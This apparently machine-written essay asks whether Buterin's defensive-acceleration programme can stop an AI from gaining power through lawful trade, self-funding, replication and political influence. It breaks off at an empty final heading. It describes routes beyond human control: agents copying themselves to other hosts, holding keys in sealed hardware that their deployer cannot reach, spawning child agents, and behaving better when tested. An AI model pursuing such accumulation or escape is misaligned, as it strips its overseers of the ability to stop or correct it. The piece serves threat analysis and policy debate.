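# Lawful accumulation of money, compute and influence by AI: a takeover route that defensive technology may not reach

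## Defensive acceleration, AI takeover and the claim at issue

Defensive acceleration (usually d/acc) is a programme for making the world safer by speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and spread power instead of concentrating it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and has reworked it in several essays since. Typical defensive technologies are secure software, clean indoor air, vaccines that a local clinic can make, and apps that warn people of scams. Such tools might protect people from a hostile AI as well as from hostile people. But an AI might gain power without open hostility, by earning money legally, buying computing power with it and trading with willing partners. Whether d/acc covers that case depends on what counts as a takeover and on what the defences do.

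### Misalignment and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a model on examples and reward the behaviour they like, but the model may learn goals that only resemble the ones they had in mind. Buterin argues in *My techno-optimism* that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting humans that holds up in an unexpected situation. He also describes instrumental convergence, the argument that acquiring resources and staying safe help with a very wide range of final goals. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off. People own the resources and can switch the AI off, so a conflict can arise without malice on either side. Buterin calls this a speculative hypothesis, though one that has survived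 more than a decade of scrutiny. Money is a very general resource, so if the argument holds, a misaligned AI would have reason to seek it.

Takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future, by force or otherwise, and people cannot take it back. The violent version may end in extinction. Buterin illustrates the quiet version with a thought experiment in which you are the legal slave of an eight-year-old and have plenty of time to talk. He thinks you could persuade the child to sign a paper setting you free, and for the same reason he doubts that humans could stay in charge of far cleverer machines for long. Even if everyone survives, he fears a world in which people live comfortably as pets. People might also give up control on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reviewed the debate over this idea in *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026). He thinks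 that most leaders of AI companies know how unwelcome a handover is but have no better plan.

Estimates of the danger are personal judgements and vary widely. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 per cent. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (November 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Christiano's remark followed a report on how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz also takes the risk seriously, but he thinks many people changed their forecasts too much in response to the report.

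### What d/acc asks for

Buterin calls a technology offensive if it makes it easier to do things that go against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to, and defensive if it makes it easier to resist such things. He sorts defences into four domains. Two are physical: large-scale defence, where he cares most about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, and defence against disease. The other two concern information. Cyber-defence covers cases where reasonable people easily agree on who the attacker is, such as a break-in to a cryptocurrency wallet. Info-defence covers cases where it is harder to agree, such as misinformation and many scams. His favourite example of info-defence is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

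So the whole scheme presupposes an attacker, even if people sometimes disagree about who it is.

The second commitment is to strengthen defence without handing more power to central authorities. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for technologies that do this because central authorities are often the source of the risk. His example is Covid, which government-funded research may have caused and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne. He also ran nine small polls asking whether people would prefer one body to have a monopoly on advanced AI for a decade or everyone to wait ten years for it, and a majority chose the delay in all nine. The respondents were his online followers, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion, but they do show how widely his audience shares his distrust. In November 2026 he extended that distrust to well-meaning companies.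 Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, rejects the plan for such companies to race to build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe, because he sees no practical difference between this and an openly domineering plan. He is also wary of mass surveillance in the name of safety, and iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026) reports his warning about identity checks for every kind of interaction with AI.

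His third preference is that people build AI that works like "mecha suits for the human mind", after the piloted robot armour of science fiction, rather than "new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life". A suit responds to its wearer all the time, so it does nothing catastrophic unless the wearer means it to. An AI that runs a business, keeps the profits and pays for its own computers is close to what he warns against, so d/acc clearly has a view about lawful accumulation. But a preference about what people should build gives little protection against a system that someone has already built and released.

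Buterin backs two firmer measures, legal liability for harm and the ability to cut the world's AI computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency. He describes both as stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, so something more durable has to be in place by then. He intends the defensive technologies to fill that role.

### Three routes to takeover, and the defences against them

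The January 2025 essay contains Buterin's shortest statement of how those technologies bear on AI. He asks how an AI would take over the world, and gives three answers with a defence for each:

- It hacks our computers. The answer is cyber-defence.
- It creates a "super-plague". The answer is defence against disease.
- It convinces us, either to trust it or to distrust each other. The answer is info-defence.

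He does not claim that the list is complete, but six months later he discussed the same three dangers at much greater length when replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives only one side enormous new powers. He argues that if the strongest AI can do all that building, the second strongest can fit sensors, lamps and air filters in everyone's buildings.

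He roughly estimates that better air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, quick testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. The combined factor of 18, he thinks, would stop even measles from spreading. On hacking, he argues that software developers with access to the same bug-finding AI as attackers will find the bugs before they release the code. His evidence for this is weaker, because he relies on a trendline of falling bug rates from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. To protect people from persuasion, he wants them to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and checks what others tell them.

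These defences do not have to work perfectly. Buterin argues that a good chance of an attack partly failing could deter "an AI that already occupies a powerful position in the world". The defences start to matter once the AI is powerful and considering an attack. He spends little time on how it became powerful, which is the question the lawful route raises. He mentions the "godlike economic and destructive powers" of the scenario's leading AI, then discusses the destructive powers and persuasion. He brings up the factories on the prairies mainly to show how quickly the other side could build its defences.

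Buterin's plan needs physical security to stay in the hands of local authorities that are not all puppets of the leading AI, and he worries that governments "could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American data-analysis company. So one of the conditions the defences rest on could fail through ordinary purchasing, without any attack for a firewall or air filter to stop.

In September 2026 Buterin still called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring" (CoinGape, *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*). In November he argued that slower growth in data centres would allow more time to "harden the world" against cyberattacks and biological risks (Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*).

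Buterin does consider economic power. In the 2023 essay he notes that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, and he doubts that many competing superintelligent AIs would stay in balance. He has seen concentration in Ethereum, where one program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 per cent of the network that validates transactions. Its share fell below 45 per cent, which he credits to deliberate, coordinated effort by people rather than to the market. In the reply to *AI 2027* he wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough that no one gets far ahead. These remedies for concentration might well slow an AI that was buying up the economy, but they work through social pressure and policy, and a defence programme that funds secure code and clean air would not deliver them.

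### How an account, a company and a stablecoin hold assets

To gain power through trade, an AI needs a place to keep its earnings and a way to spend them. Three ordinary devices largely meet these needs.

A bank account is a record of what the bank owes its customer. When the customer pays someone, the bank lowers one figure and the payee's bank raises another. Banks act on instructions from anyone with the right credentials, and a program can hold them. But the bank must know who the customer is, and it can refuse a payment or freeze the balance when a court orders it to.

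A company is an organisation that the law treats as a separate person. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow, sue and owe tax in its own name, and it carries on when its founders leave or die. Shareholders own it. Directors are responsible for running it, but they routinely delegate decisions to staff and can also delegate them to software.

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Typically an issuer holds cash and short-term government debt and promises to exchange tokens for dollars. The tokens are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Anyone who knows the right secret number, called a private key, can send them. Software can hold a private key as easily as a person can, and the ledger does not require a name. But the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address,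 and anyone who wants to turn tokens into money in a bank usually has to pass an identity check.

Suppose a founder registers a software business (the example firm), opens a bank account for it and gives an AI the login. The AI writes an invoicing program, sells subscriptions to other businesses, rents servers from a cloud provider and pays a designer abroad in stablecoins. It files its taxes on time and gives customers what they paid for. As long as the founder can step in and close the account, the arrangement looks like any other business with good software. If the founder can no longer do so in practice, only the AI directs the wealth held in the account, company and tokens, though the firm may look unchanged from the outside.

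### The claim

The argument against relying on d/acc is that defensive technology makes attacks fail or harder to carry out, but an AI that gains power by lawful trade attacks nobody. It doesn't break into computers or release pathogens, and it need not lie about its product. Its trading partners agree to each deal and are often better off. A scam detector would correctly find nothing wrong with the example firm's invoices. Yet enough such deals might leave an AI owning so much, and so many people dependent on it, that humans could not take back control. Defences against hacking, pandemics and manipulation would have almost nothing to act on until it was too late.

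Parts of Buterin's thinking strengthen the argument. He admires Switzerland and island states because they make voluntary trade easy and invasion hard. A world like that would stop an AI that tried to invade, but it would suit one that made its money through trade. Buterin also found that it is hard for a decentralised community to act against a harm with no obvious attacker. When he proposed that Gitcoin, a crowdfunding scheme for public goods, let people pay to reduce a project's funding, many of its users hated the idea.

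The claim raises two separate questions. The first is whether the gap is real. It may not be if AI systems cannot earn enough on their own, if lawful wealth never becomes control that people cannot undo, or if an AI on this path would eventually have to hide its identity or resist a shutdown, which defences can catch. The second is which levers could fill the gap. A lever here is any rule, institution or technical limit that could slow, expose or stop the build-up of assets under an AI's own direction. Many institutions already deal with people who have attacked no one. Banks check identities, competition authorities review mergers and tax offices collect from honest firms. Nearly all of these institutions are central authorities, which d/acc was designed to avoid strengthening, so closing the gap may mean giving up some of what Buterin set out to protect.

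## Telling delegated AI commerce from accumulation by an AI itself

In delegated AI commerce, an AI buys, sells or invests for a principal (the person or organisation it acts for) who owns the proceeds and can stop it. In autonomous accumulation, an AI system itself directs the build-up of assets, and no person can in practice withdraw the assets or stop the build-up. The example firm sells the same software and files the same tax returns whether or not its founder can still close its account, so anyone who wants to act on that difference has to look beyond these records.

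### Five questions to ask

- Who set the goal?
- Who receives the profit?
- Who can withdraw the funds?
- Who can stop the system?
- Would it keep running if its principal left?

The answers about withdrawing and stopping determine whether a case is delegated commerce or autonomous accumulation, because the definition of autonomous accumulation depends on them. The other answers help show whether human control is likely to last and who should be responsible if it fails.

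Knowing who set the goal helps to assign responsibility, and an owner who can state the goal has some chance of noticing when the system departs from it. But a person writes the first instruction for nearly every AI system, including one that nobody can later stop. That instruction may be as loose as "make money", and a misaligned AI may be pursuing something else. Other people can also add instructions. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, each agent had an owner, but other people could reach it by email and chat, and the experimenters recruited twenty researchers to interact with the agents.

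Whoever receives an AI system's profit has a reason to keep it running and is an obvious person to tax or sue, but may not control it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that pay for their own operation. In one arrangement, each copy of the system has a private wallet and a second wallet that it shares with its developer. When the private balance passes a threshold, the system sends part of the surplus to the shared wallet. The developer gets an income but doesn't control the system's working money. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay developers to appear before fully independent wallets do, because developers have more reason to build them. People can also have control without taking any profit. Many founders leave all the profit in a growing company for years, though they could take it out at any time.

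A person who can withdraw the funds can undo the accumulation, but a legal right to the funds does not guarantee that ability. If the example firm keeps its reserves in stablecoins and only the AI has the private key, the founder legally owns the tokens but cannot move them. The issuer might freeze them, but that would not return them to the founder. Withdrawal also recovers only unspent money, and a firm that spends its earnings on servers and long contracts may keep very little in the bank.

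*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that people call autonomy. "Intelligence autonomy" means acting on perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, and "execution autonomy" means resisting tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but an administrator can usually switch off the servers they run on. Giving an agent a crypto wallet doesn't change this. The wallet lets it pay without a person approving each payment, but Allen and colleagues call that automation, and software can do the same through ordinary financial systems.

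Whoever can shut an AI down is often not its principal, though. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but it has little reason to while the customer pays and breaks no rules. Shutting down one copy of a system may also leave other copies running elsewhere.

Asking what would happen if the principal died, went bankrupt or lost interest shows how much the system still depends on human money, passwords and signatures. However, many harmless arrangements also continue without their owners, such as standing orders and companies whose founders have died. In those cases an heir, executor or liquidator takes over the power to stop them, so a second question is whether anyone would inherit the principal's powers, including the keys. The principal can also simulate leaving by withholding money and approvals for a month and watching what the system does, although a misaligned AI that recognised the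 test might behave better than it otherwise would.

### The self-sovereign agent

In an April 2026 paper, Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a long-lived AI system that obtains and spends whatever it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts online without continuous human involvement. They divide the definition into four properties, which overlap only partly with the five questions.

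| Property | Meaning | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | It performs tasks without real-time human oversight | None: a delegated agent can do this too |
| Resource autonomy | It earns, manages and spends enough to keep going without a fixed human sponsor | Would it keep running if its principal left? |
| Persistence | It can move or copy itself, so no single actor can easily shut it down | Who can stop the system? |
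| Adaptive capability | It changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change | None directly, but it affects how long the other answers stay true |

They treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computers and can end the agent by revoking its credentials. Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own money and breaks even, which they write as E[R] ≥ C. E[R] is its expected revenue over a period such as a week, and C is the total cost of servers, external tools, transaction fees, failed attempts and running the model. A Level 2 agent still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.

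A Level 3 agent gets round this by copying itself to other hosts. It becomes hard to remove once it starts new copies faster than people can take old ones down. At Level 4 the agent can also rewrite its own strategies and code, and test the changes, when platform or market conditions become unfavourable. Qu and colleagues think all this could come soon, though they admit there is little evidence yet that agents can support themselves for long.

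Qu and colleagues' definition does not specify where the profit goes or who can withdraw funds. They treat both as design choices. For example, each copy might keep everything it earns, or the copies might share a wallet with the developer, who could then cut off their funds by emptying it. The goal always comes from a person, because the analysis covers only agents that pursue a developer's fixed objective, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. By their account, then, a system can have a human-written goal and still be beyond human control.

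The bigger difference is that they define survival, whereas autonomous accumulation concerns wealth. An agent that earned $40 a week and spent it all on servers could be fully self-sovereign and never build up significant wealth. An AI running the example firm from a single rented server could grow rich without ever reaching Level 3. Its host could shut it down but would have no obvious reason to. Copies help an agent survive attempts to remove it, and few people try to remove a lawful business. So a search for self-sovereign agents might miss the kind of AI that the lawful route involves.

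### Four cases

A shopping agent is easy to classify as delegated commerce. Someone asks it to buy running shoes and gives it a payment card with a $100 limit. The buyer set the goal, gets the shoes, and can cancel the card or close the app. The agent has nothing more to do unless the buyer gives it another errand. Using a crypto wallet instead of a card would not change who sets the goal, who benefits, who can stop the agent, or whether it keeps going without a new errand.

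An AI-managed investment fund is harder to classify, partly because outsiders may not know whether an AI is managing it. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) started with about 1,900 AI-labelled crypto projects and looked closely at ten that offered investment services. Only three actively traded with pooled money, while two followed passive strategies and five gave advice or ran simulations. One of the advisers, TrueNorth, could place trades through a user's wallet, but only with the user's approval.

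Four of the ten projects published their wallet addresses. Even for these, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had started the trades, because a blockchain records trades but not who decided to make them. They did not choose the ten as a representative sample, but the same problem would arise with any fund that trades on a blockchain.

The profit is hard to trace as well. Yu and colleagues examined 11 agent treasuries, a group that only partly overlapped with the ten projects, and found more than $30 million of gains on paper. But people who held the related tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million, and the top 1 per cent of wallets took 81.4 per cent of all the gains. Identifiable teams or online collectives ran all the agents in the ten-project sample, so these funds look like delegated commerce. In some of them, people may be trading by hand under an AI label.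 A regulator who relied on branding to find autonomous AI could therefore identify human businesses instead.

Sigil Wen, by contrast, announced Automaton on X on 17 February 2026 as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. Wen's manifesto distinguishes, much as this section does, between agents that act on behalf of a human and "automatons" that act entirely on their own.

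According to the documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton*, a person starts the program and enters a name, an opening instruction and a creator's address. The program generates an Ethereum wallet, then repeatedly reasons, acts and observes the result. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper AI model and drops non-essential tasks, and at zero it stops. It can edit its own code. It can also start a "child" by setting up another server, funding a new wallet and writing the child's opening instruction. The servers come from Conway Cloud, which David Christopher describes in Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* as a marketplace that sells computing and access to AI models for stablecoins, without an account or identity check.

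The creator sets the first agent's goal, but a child agent's goal comes from its parent agent. Conway Research lists commands that let the creator check the agent's status, read its logs and add funds, but none for withdrawing money. The creator has "full audit rights" over changes to the code, but being able to read about a change is a much weaker power than being able to reverse it. A creator who runs the program on their own computer could presumably copy the wallet's key, and could certainly turn the computer off. An agent on Conway Cloud depends on Conway for its server, and many of the models offered there come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which could refuse to serve the agent.

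The code is public and its parts fit together plausibly, but this does not show that any automaton has sustained itself for long or created child automatons that did. Christopher wrote that it was "yet to be verified" whether Conway Cloud delivers at any meaningful scale.

ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that Buterin answered Wen on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong". He objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, roughly how far an AI's decisions are from the human judgement that could correct them. He thought lengthening it produces useless content today and, once AI is powerful enough, risks an irreversible outcome against humanity. He also objected that an agent that relies on OpenAI and Anthropic is not sovereign at all. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks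 Debate* makes a similar point, that attaching a wallet to an agent does not decentralise the model behind it.

These two objections are in tension. If OpenAI and Anthropic can cut an automaton off, people can still stop it, and it falls short of autonomous accumulation for the same reason Buterin rejects the word "sovereign". An automaton running on a freely downloadable model would meet his complaint about dependence but would be more dangerous. Nader Dabit, a software executive, defended the project by arguing that crypto has always advanced through odd experiments. Christopher shares Buterin's doubts about the direction but wants more such experiments in controlled settings, so that people learn about the risks early.

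The evidence is weaker still for Manfred, an AI agent that was reported in May 2026 to have formed its own company. Its developer is Justice Conder, founder of Fraction Software in Kent, Ohio. In Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, he claims only that it was the first such case "to the company's knowledge". According to the website Claw Times, Manfred filled in the US tax form for an employer identification number, received the number, opened an insured bank account and created a crypto wallet, all without a human telling it what to do next. Both reports rely on Conder's own statement.

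Even if everything happened as he described, it would show only that software can complete the paperwork. Outsiders would still not know who can empty the account or shut Manfred down. Banks have to identify their customers, so the bank's records presumably name a person or a human-owned firm.

Meow is a more ordinary service that offers business accounts. Its *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* invites people to ask Claude, ChatGPT or another assistant to form a company and open its bank account. The records could look much like Manfred's, but a person asked for the company and owns it. On the public evidence, Manfred is also delegated commerce.

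### Owners on paper

Suppose the founder of the example firm still controls it by every formal test. She is the only shareholder and director, she has the bank login and the wallet key, and nothing happens without her approval. But she approves whatever the AI proposes, usually within seconds, and what she knows about the business comes from reports the AI writes.

There is a decent argument that an owner who never intervenes still controls the system, because she keeps the power to overrule it. Shareholders can vote with management for twenty years and then revolt, and a divorce or a tax bill can suddenly turn a passive owner into an active one. But the owner has to know when to step in, and she gets her information from the system she would be overruling. Buterin's eight-year-old slave owner also has complete legal authority until the child signs it away.

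Her record would help to settle the question, including whether she has ever rejected a large proposal, whether the firm then did what she wanted, and whether an outside accountant checks the reports. Perhaps the best test is whether the firm would survive if she handed it to a different manager, human or software. If it would, the AI is in the position of a trusted employee. Otherwise her signature is close to a formality, and the firm can pass from delegated commerce into autonomous accumulation without a transfer or filing that an outsider would notice. TrueNorth's safeguard, approval before each transaction, gives no protection against this when the person approves everything.

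Conversely, people could present their own decisions as an AI's. Qu and colleagues warn that if the law gave agents full legal personhood, people could use that status as a liability shield by blaming a supposedly independent AI.

### Many agents on one model

Someone who applies the five questions to one system at a time could miss a pattern across many. For example, 100,000 firms might each have an attentive owner and an AI agent that runs on the same model. Each owner can stop their own agent and withdraw their own money. But if the model tends to favour certain suppliers, or to reinvest in computing, a great deal of money will move the same way without any owner having chosen it. If the model is misaligned, all the agents may share the same unintended goal.

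There is some evidence that the choice of model shapes how a group of agents behaves. Euronews (2026) reported on a test in which the company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each for about two weeks. The rules were the same everywhere and forbade theft, violence, deception and hoarding. The results, as Euronews gave them, differed enormously:

- With Grok 4.1, the agents committed 183 crimes in four days and then all died.
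- With Gemini 3 Flash, they committed more than 680 crimes in 15 days, and the number was still rising.
- With ChatGPT-5 Mini, they committed only two crimes but neglected to keep themselves alive, and all were dead within seven days.
- With Claude, they committed no crimes and all survived.

The test ran only one world per model, which is a tiny sample, and the ten agents in each world may have become alike by reacting to each other. It also provides little evidence about agents that work for separate owners under separate instructions. Still, the differences are large enough that it is risky to assume 100,000 agents running on one model are 100,000 independent decision-makers.

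For such a group, it makes sense to ask the five questions about the model as well as about each agent. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once. This is a safeguard, but it also gives one company a great deal of power. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, each owner can still stop their own agent, but nobody can stop all the agents.

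### Rules that fit one category and misfire on the other

Rules for delegated commerce assume that a principal exists. *Web4* (Reilly, 2026), a draft technical specification from August, calls for agents to operate under "recorded, bounded, and revocable authority". The shopping agent fits this well, because the card keeps a record, the limit is $100 and the buyer can cancel. But nobody could revoke the authority of an AI that no one controls. Such an AI would either stay outside the scheme or enter the name of a person who has no real power. The scheme would also accept the founder who approves everything, because that arrangement meets all its requirements.

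Rules for autonomous systems fail in the opposite direction, when the system does have an owner. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would have Delaware create a legal form for such systems, the "artificial intelligence company", so that a definite entity is responsible and liable for damages. This would give the victims of an ownerless system something to sue, but an owner, if there is one, may be able to leave debts with the software. Qu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds while the people who enable it or benefit from it stay liable. The section on ownership rules covers whether the law already allows a company without humans.

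Qu and colleagues also suggest adding obstacles for fully automated participants, such as tests that distinguish humans from machines. Such a test would often stop the shopping agent, whose owner is harmless and easy to identify, but an AI with its own money might pay someone to pass it. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can already hire people to do physical tasks.

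## Tracing how lawful earnings become compute and influence, and how fast

To affect a whole country, an AI would have to turn its earnings into more computing power, make people depend on it, and turn that dependence into political influence. Companies routinely do all three lawfully.

Suppose the example firm starts with $100,000 of capital and its founder owns it only on paper. The AI reinvests everything the firm earns.

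### From the first sale to political influence

The firm first has to earn money. It sells subscriptions to its invoicing program, takes freelance coding jobs through online marketplaces and perhaps trades with its spare cash. Agents that operate on a blockchain can also launch tokens, sell analysis or quote prices at which they will buy and sell an asset, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on agents that outlive their owners. All of this is lawful in principle, though some of it requires a licence, and no rule stops the firm from working all night or answering every customer within seconds. The firm would break the law if it lied to customers about the product, traded on inside information or placed fake orders to move a price.

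A company may generally keep its profits instead of paying them out, but it may not lie to its bank about who owns it or hide income from the tax office. Some agents can now hold money themselves, more securely than a bank customer can. An agent can run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read, and generate its own wallet key there. Nobody can then extract the key, including the person who deployed the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes such an agent as one that none of the companies and networks behind it can stop. That seems too strong for an agent that saves in a major stablecoin, since the issuer can still freeze the tokens. The arrangement itself may be legal. *The Agent Economy* (2026) treats agents' financial independence as a goal and proposes that they own assets and make binding agreements through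 their own wallets, as "genuine economic peers to humans".

The firm then buys compute, the processors and server time that AI models run on. Conway Cloud is one seller that accepts cryptocurrency, and Qu and colleagues list others. The agents they describe start a new copy of themselves whenever their savings pass a set budget, and the copy also earns money. Each copy adds labour, but ten copies selling invoicing software to the same small businesses will mostly take sales from each other, so the firm has to enter new trades as it grows.

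The firm can lawfully rent servers, but it may not have the right to copy the model that runs on them. It can copy a model if the developer has released it under a licence that permits this, and it can pay for access to a commercial model. A copy that has escaped from its developer runs on files that belong to the developer, so in most countries it would be operating unlawfully from the start, even if it traded honestly afterwards.

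With money to spare, the firm can make others depend on it. It hires contractors who come to rely on the monthly payment, lends to its customers, runs accounts that nobody else understands and buys shares in a few of its suppliers. Large companies become entangled in the same way. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* describes Amazon and Google as shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. If AI proves less profitable than investors expect, the International Monetary Fund fears that share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and promised revenue will never arrive. People run Anthropic, which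 reached this position through ordinary contracts, but an AI-run company of that size would be just as hard to let fail.

The legal lines are less sharp here than in earning or banking. Lending to consumers usually requires a licence, and large shareholders in listed companies usually have to disclose their stakes. Competition law forbids some conduct by dominant firms, such as forcing customers into exclusive deals, but being large, useful and hard to replace isn't an offence.

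Finally, the firm turns dependence into political influence. A mayor will listen to the town's largest employer without any lobbying. The firm can also hire lobbyists, pay for research and advertise. In the United States, a company may not give money directly to a candidate for federal office, but it may spend without limit on independent political advertising. Bribery is a crime almost everywhere, and many countries ban foreign donations and require lobbyists to register. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which companies use their economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies make them richer.

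Money does not reliably buy political influence. Voters' worries about AI arguably helped the Democrats, many of them sceptical of data centres, to a sweeping win in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). In the same month, an AI company made the largest stock market launch on record. An AI whose wealth was spread across thousands of small, unremarkable firms might provoke less opposition than a famous industry, but it would also find it harder to coordinate their lobbying unnoticed.

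### What $100,000 could become

If the example firm's capital grows by a factor g each year, it has $100,000 × gᵗ after t years. Doubling every year gives about $102 million after ten years. Tenfold yearly growth gives $100 million after three years and $100 billion after six. After nine years it would give $100 trillion, close to the $118 trillion the whole world produced in a year, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Tenfold growth therefore has to end within a decade.

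The firm grows much faster because no human takes any profit. If the founder withdrew half of each year's profit, a firm that could have doubled every year would grow by only 50 per cent a year. After ten years it would have $5.8 million instead of $102 million.

Returns also tend to diminish as a business grows. Buying $1,000 of a company's shares barely moves the price, but buying $1 billion pushes it up, and selling that many pushes it down. A software firm wins its easiest customers first and has to spend more to win the rest. The table includes a firm that grows tenfold in its first year, after which its growth rate halves every year, from 900 per cent to 450, 225 and so on. The halving is only an assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on growth lasting.

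| Growth of the example firm | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | $800,000 | $6.4 million | $102 million |
| Tenfold every year | $100 million | $100 billion | Impossible: over eight times world output |
| Tenfold at first, then the growth rate halves yearly | $18 million | $76 million | $98 million |

After ten years the firm with fading growth is slightly behind the one that doubled steadily, and it has almost stopped growing.

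Profit margins also limit how fast a firm can grow. Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. At that margin, the example firm would need about $910,000 of sales in its first year to double its capital out of profit, and about $8.2 million to increase it tenfold. A small software firm could have a much higher margin, and customers paying a year in advance would also help, but tenfold growth from profit alone would still require sales many times the firm's capital.

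### The growth of an AI developer

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a profile of the company. In the first nine months of 2026 it was about $33 billion. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and revenue will have grown roughly tenfold in each of three consecutive years. The example firm's faster growth rate therefore has a precedent.

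But Anthropic is an extreme case. Hürriyet Daily News calls its growth the fastest of any startup, and many other startups failed in the same years. Over the past three years, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also far exceeded its revenue, and outside investors covered the difference. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. The November share sale and a private placement together raised over $107 billion. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, even though its revenue was fourteen times higher than a year earlier.

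Its growth is also slowing, from 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 per cent in the third. At 45 per cent a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.4-fold in a year, but the company's 2028 target of $190 billion to $200 billion implies that revenue will only roughly double each year until then. If the most successful AI company plans to double its revenue each year, ten years of doubling is already an optimistic assumption for the example firm, and six years of tenfold growth looks very unlikely without outside money.

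To raise outside money, the example firm would have to let people look closely at how it works, because investors would ask questions and a public share sale requires a prospectus. Investors would not necessarily get control, though. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company, but a majority of the seven will direct one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters, and investors still bought the stock. An AI-run firm with a willing founder as its public face might be able to sell shares on similar terms.

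### Catching up with a richer rival

An AI that competes with an established company has to grow faster than the company does. Let A be the AI's capital and R the rival's, and suppose they multiply by a and r each year. They are equal after T years, when A × aᵀ = R × rᵀ. Rearranging gives

T = ln(R/A) / ln(a/r)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a/r is the relative yearly growth factor. If the two grow equally fast, the AI never catches up.

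*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) gives the example of an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, 1/10,000 as much, and grows it twice as fast through unethical business practices. The formula gives a catch-up time of ln(10,000) / ln(2), or about 13 years.

In this calculation, "twice as fast" means a relative growth factor of 2. If the fund grows by 5 per cent a year, the employee's capital would have to multiply by 2.1 every year. A commenter called Hoagy compared returns of 10 per cent and 5 per cent and got 189 years. Hoagy divided by ln(1.05), but the relative growth factor is 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, so the exact answer is 198 years. The time needed varies from about a decade to two centuries, depending on what "twice as fast" means.

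The example firm would take about 20 years to match the $107 billion that Anthropic raised in November if its relative growth factor were 2, and about six years if it were 10. Those figures assume that Anthropic also keeps growing, so at a relative factor of 10 the firm would have to grow more than tenfold a year.

Hoagy also made a more important objection: people who manage money do not have to build it up from their own profits. The investment company BlackRock manages an enormous amount because clients hand over their savings. Hoagy noted that large index funds had gathered trillions of dollars with only a small price advantage. An AI that was good at investing could likewise direct much more wealth than it owned. This would be delegated commerce as long as clients could withdraw their money, but until they did, the AI would choose which companies received it.

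### An escaped copy

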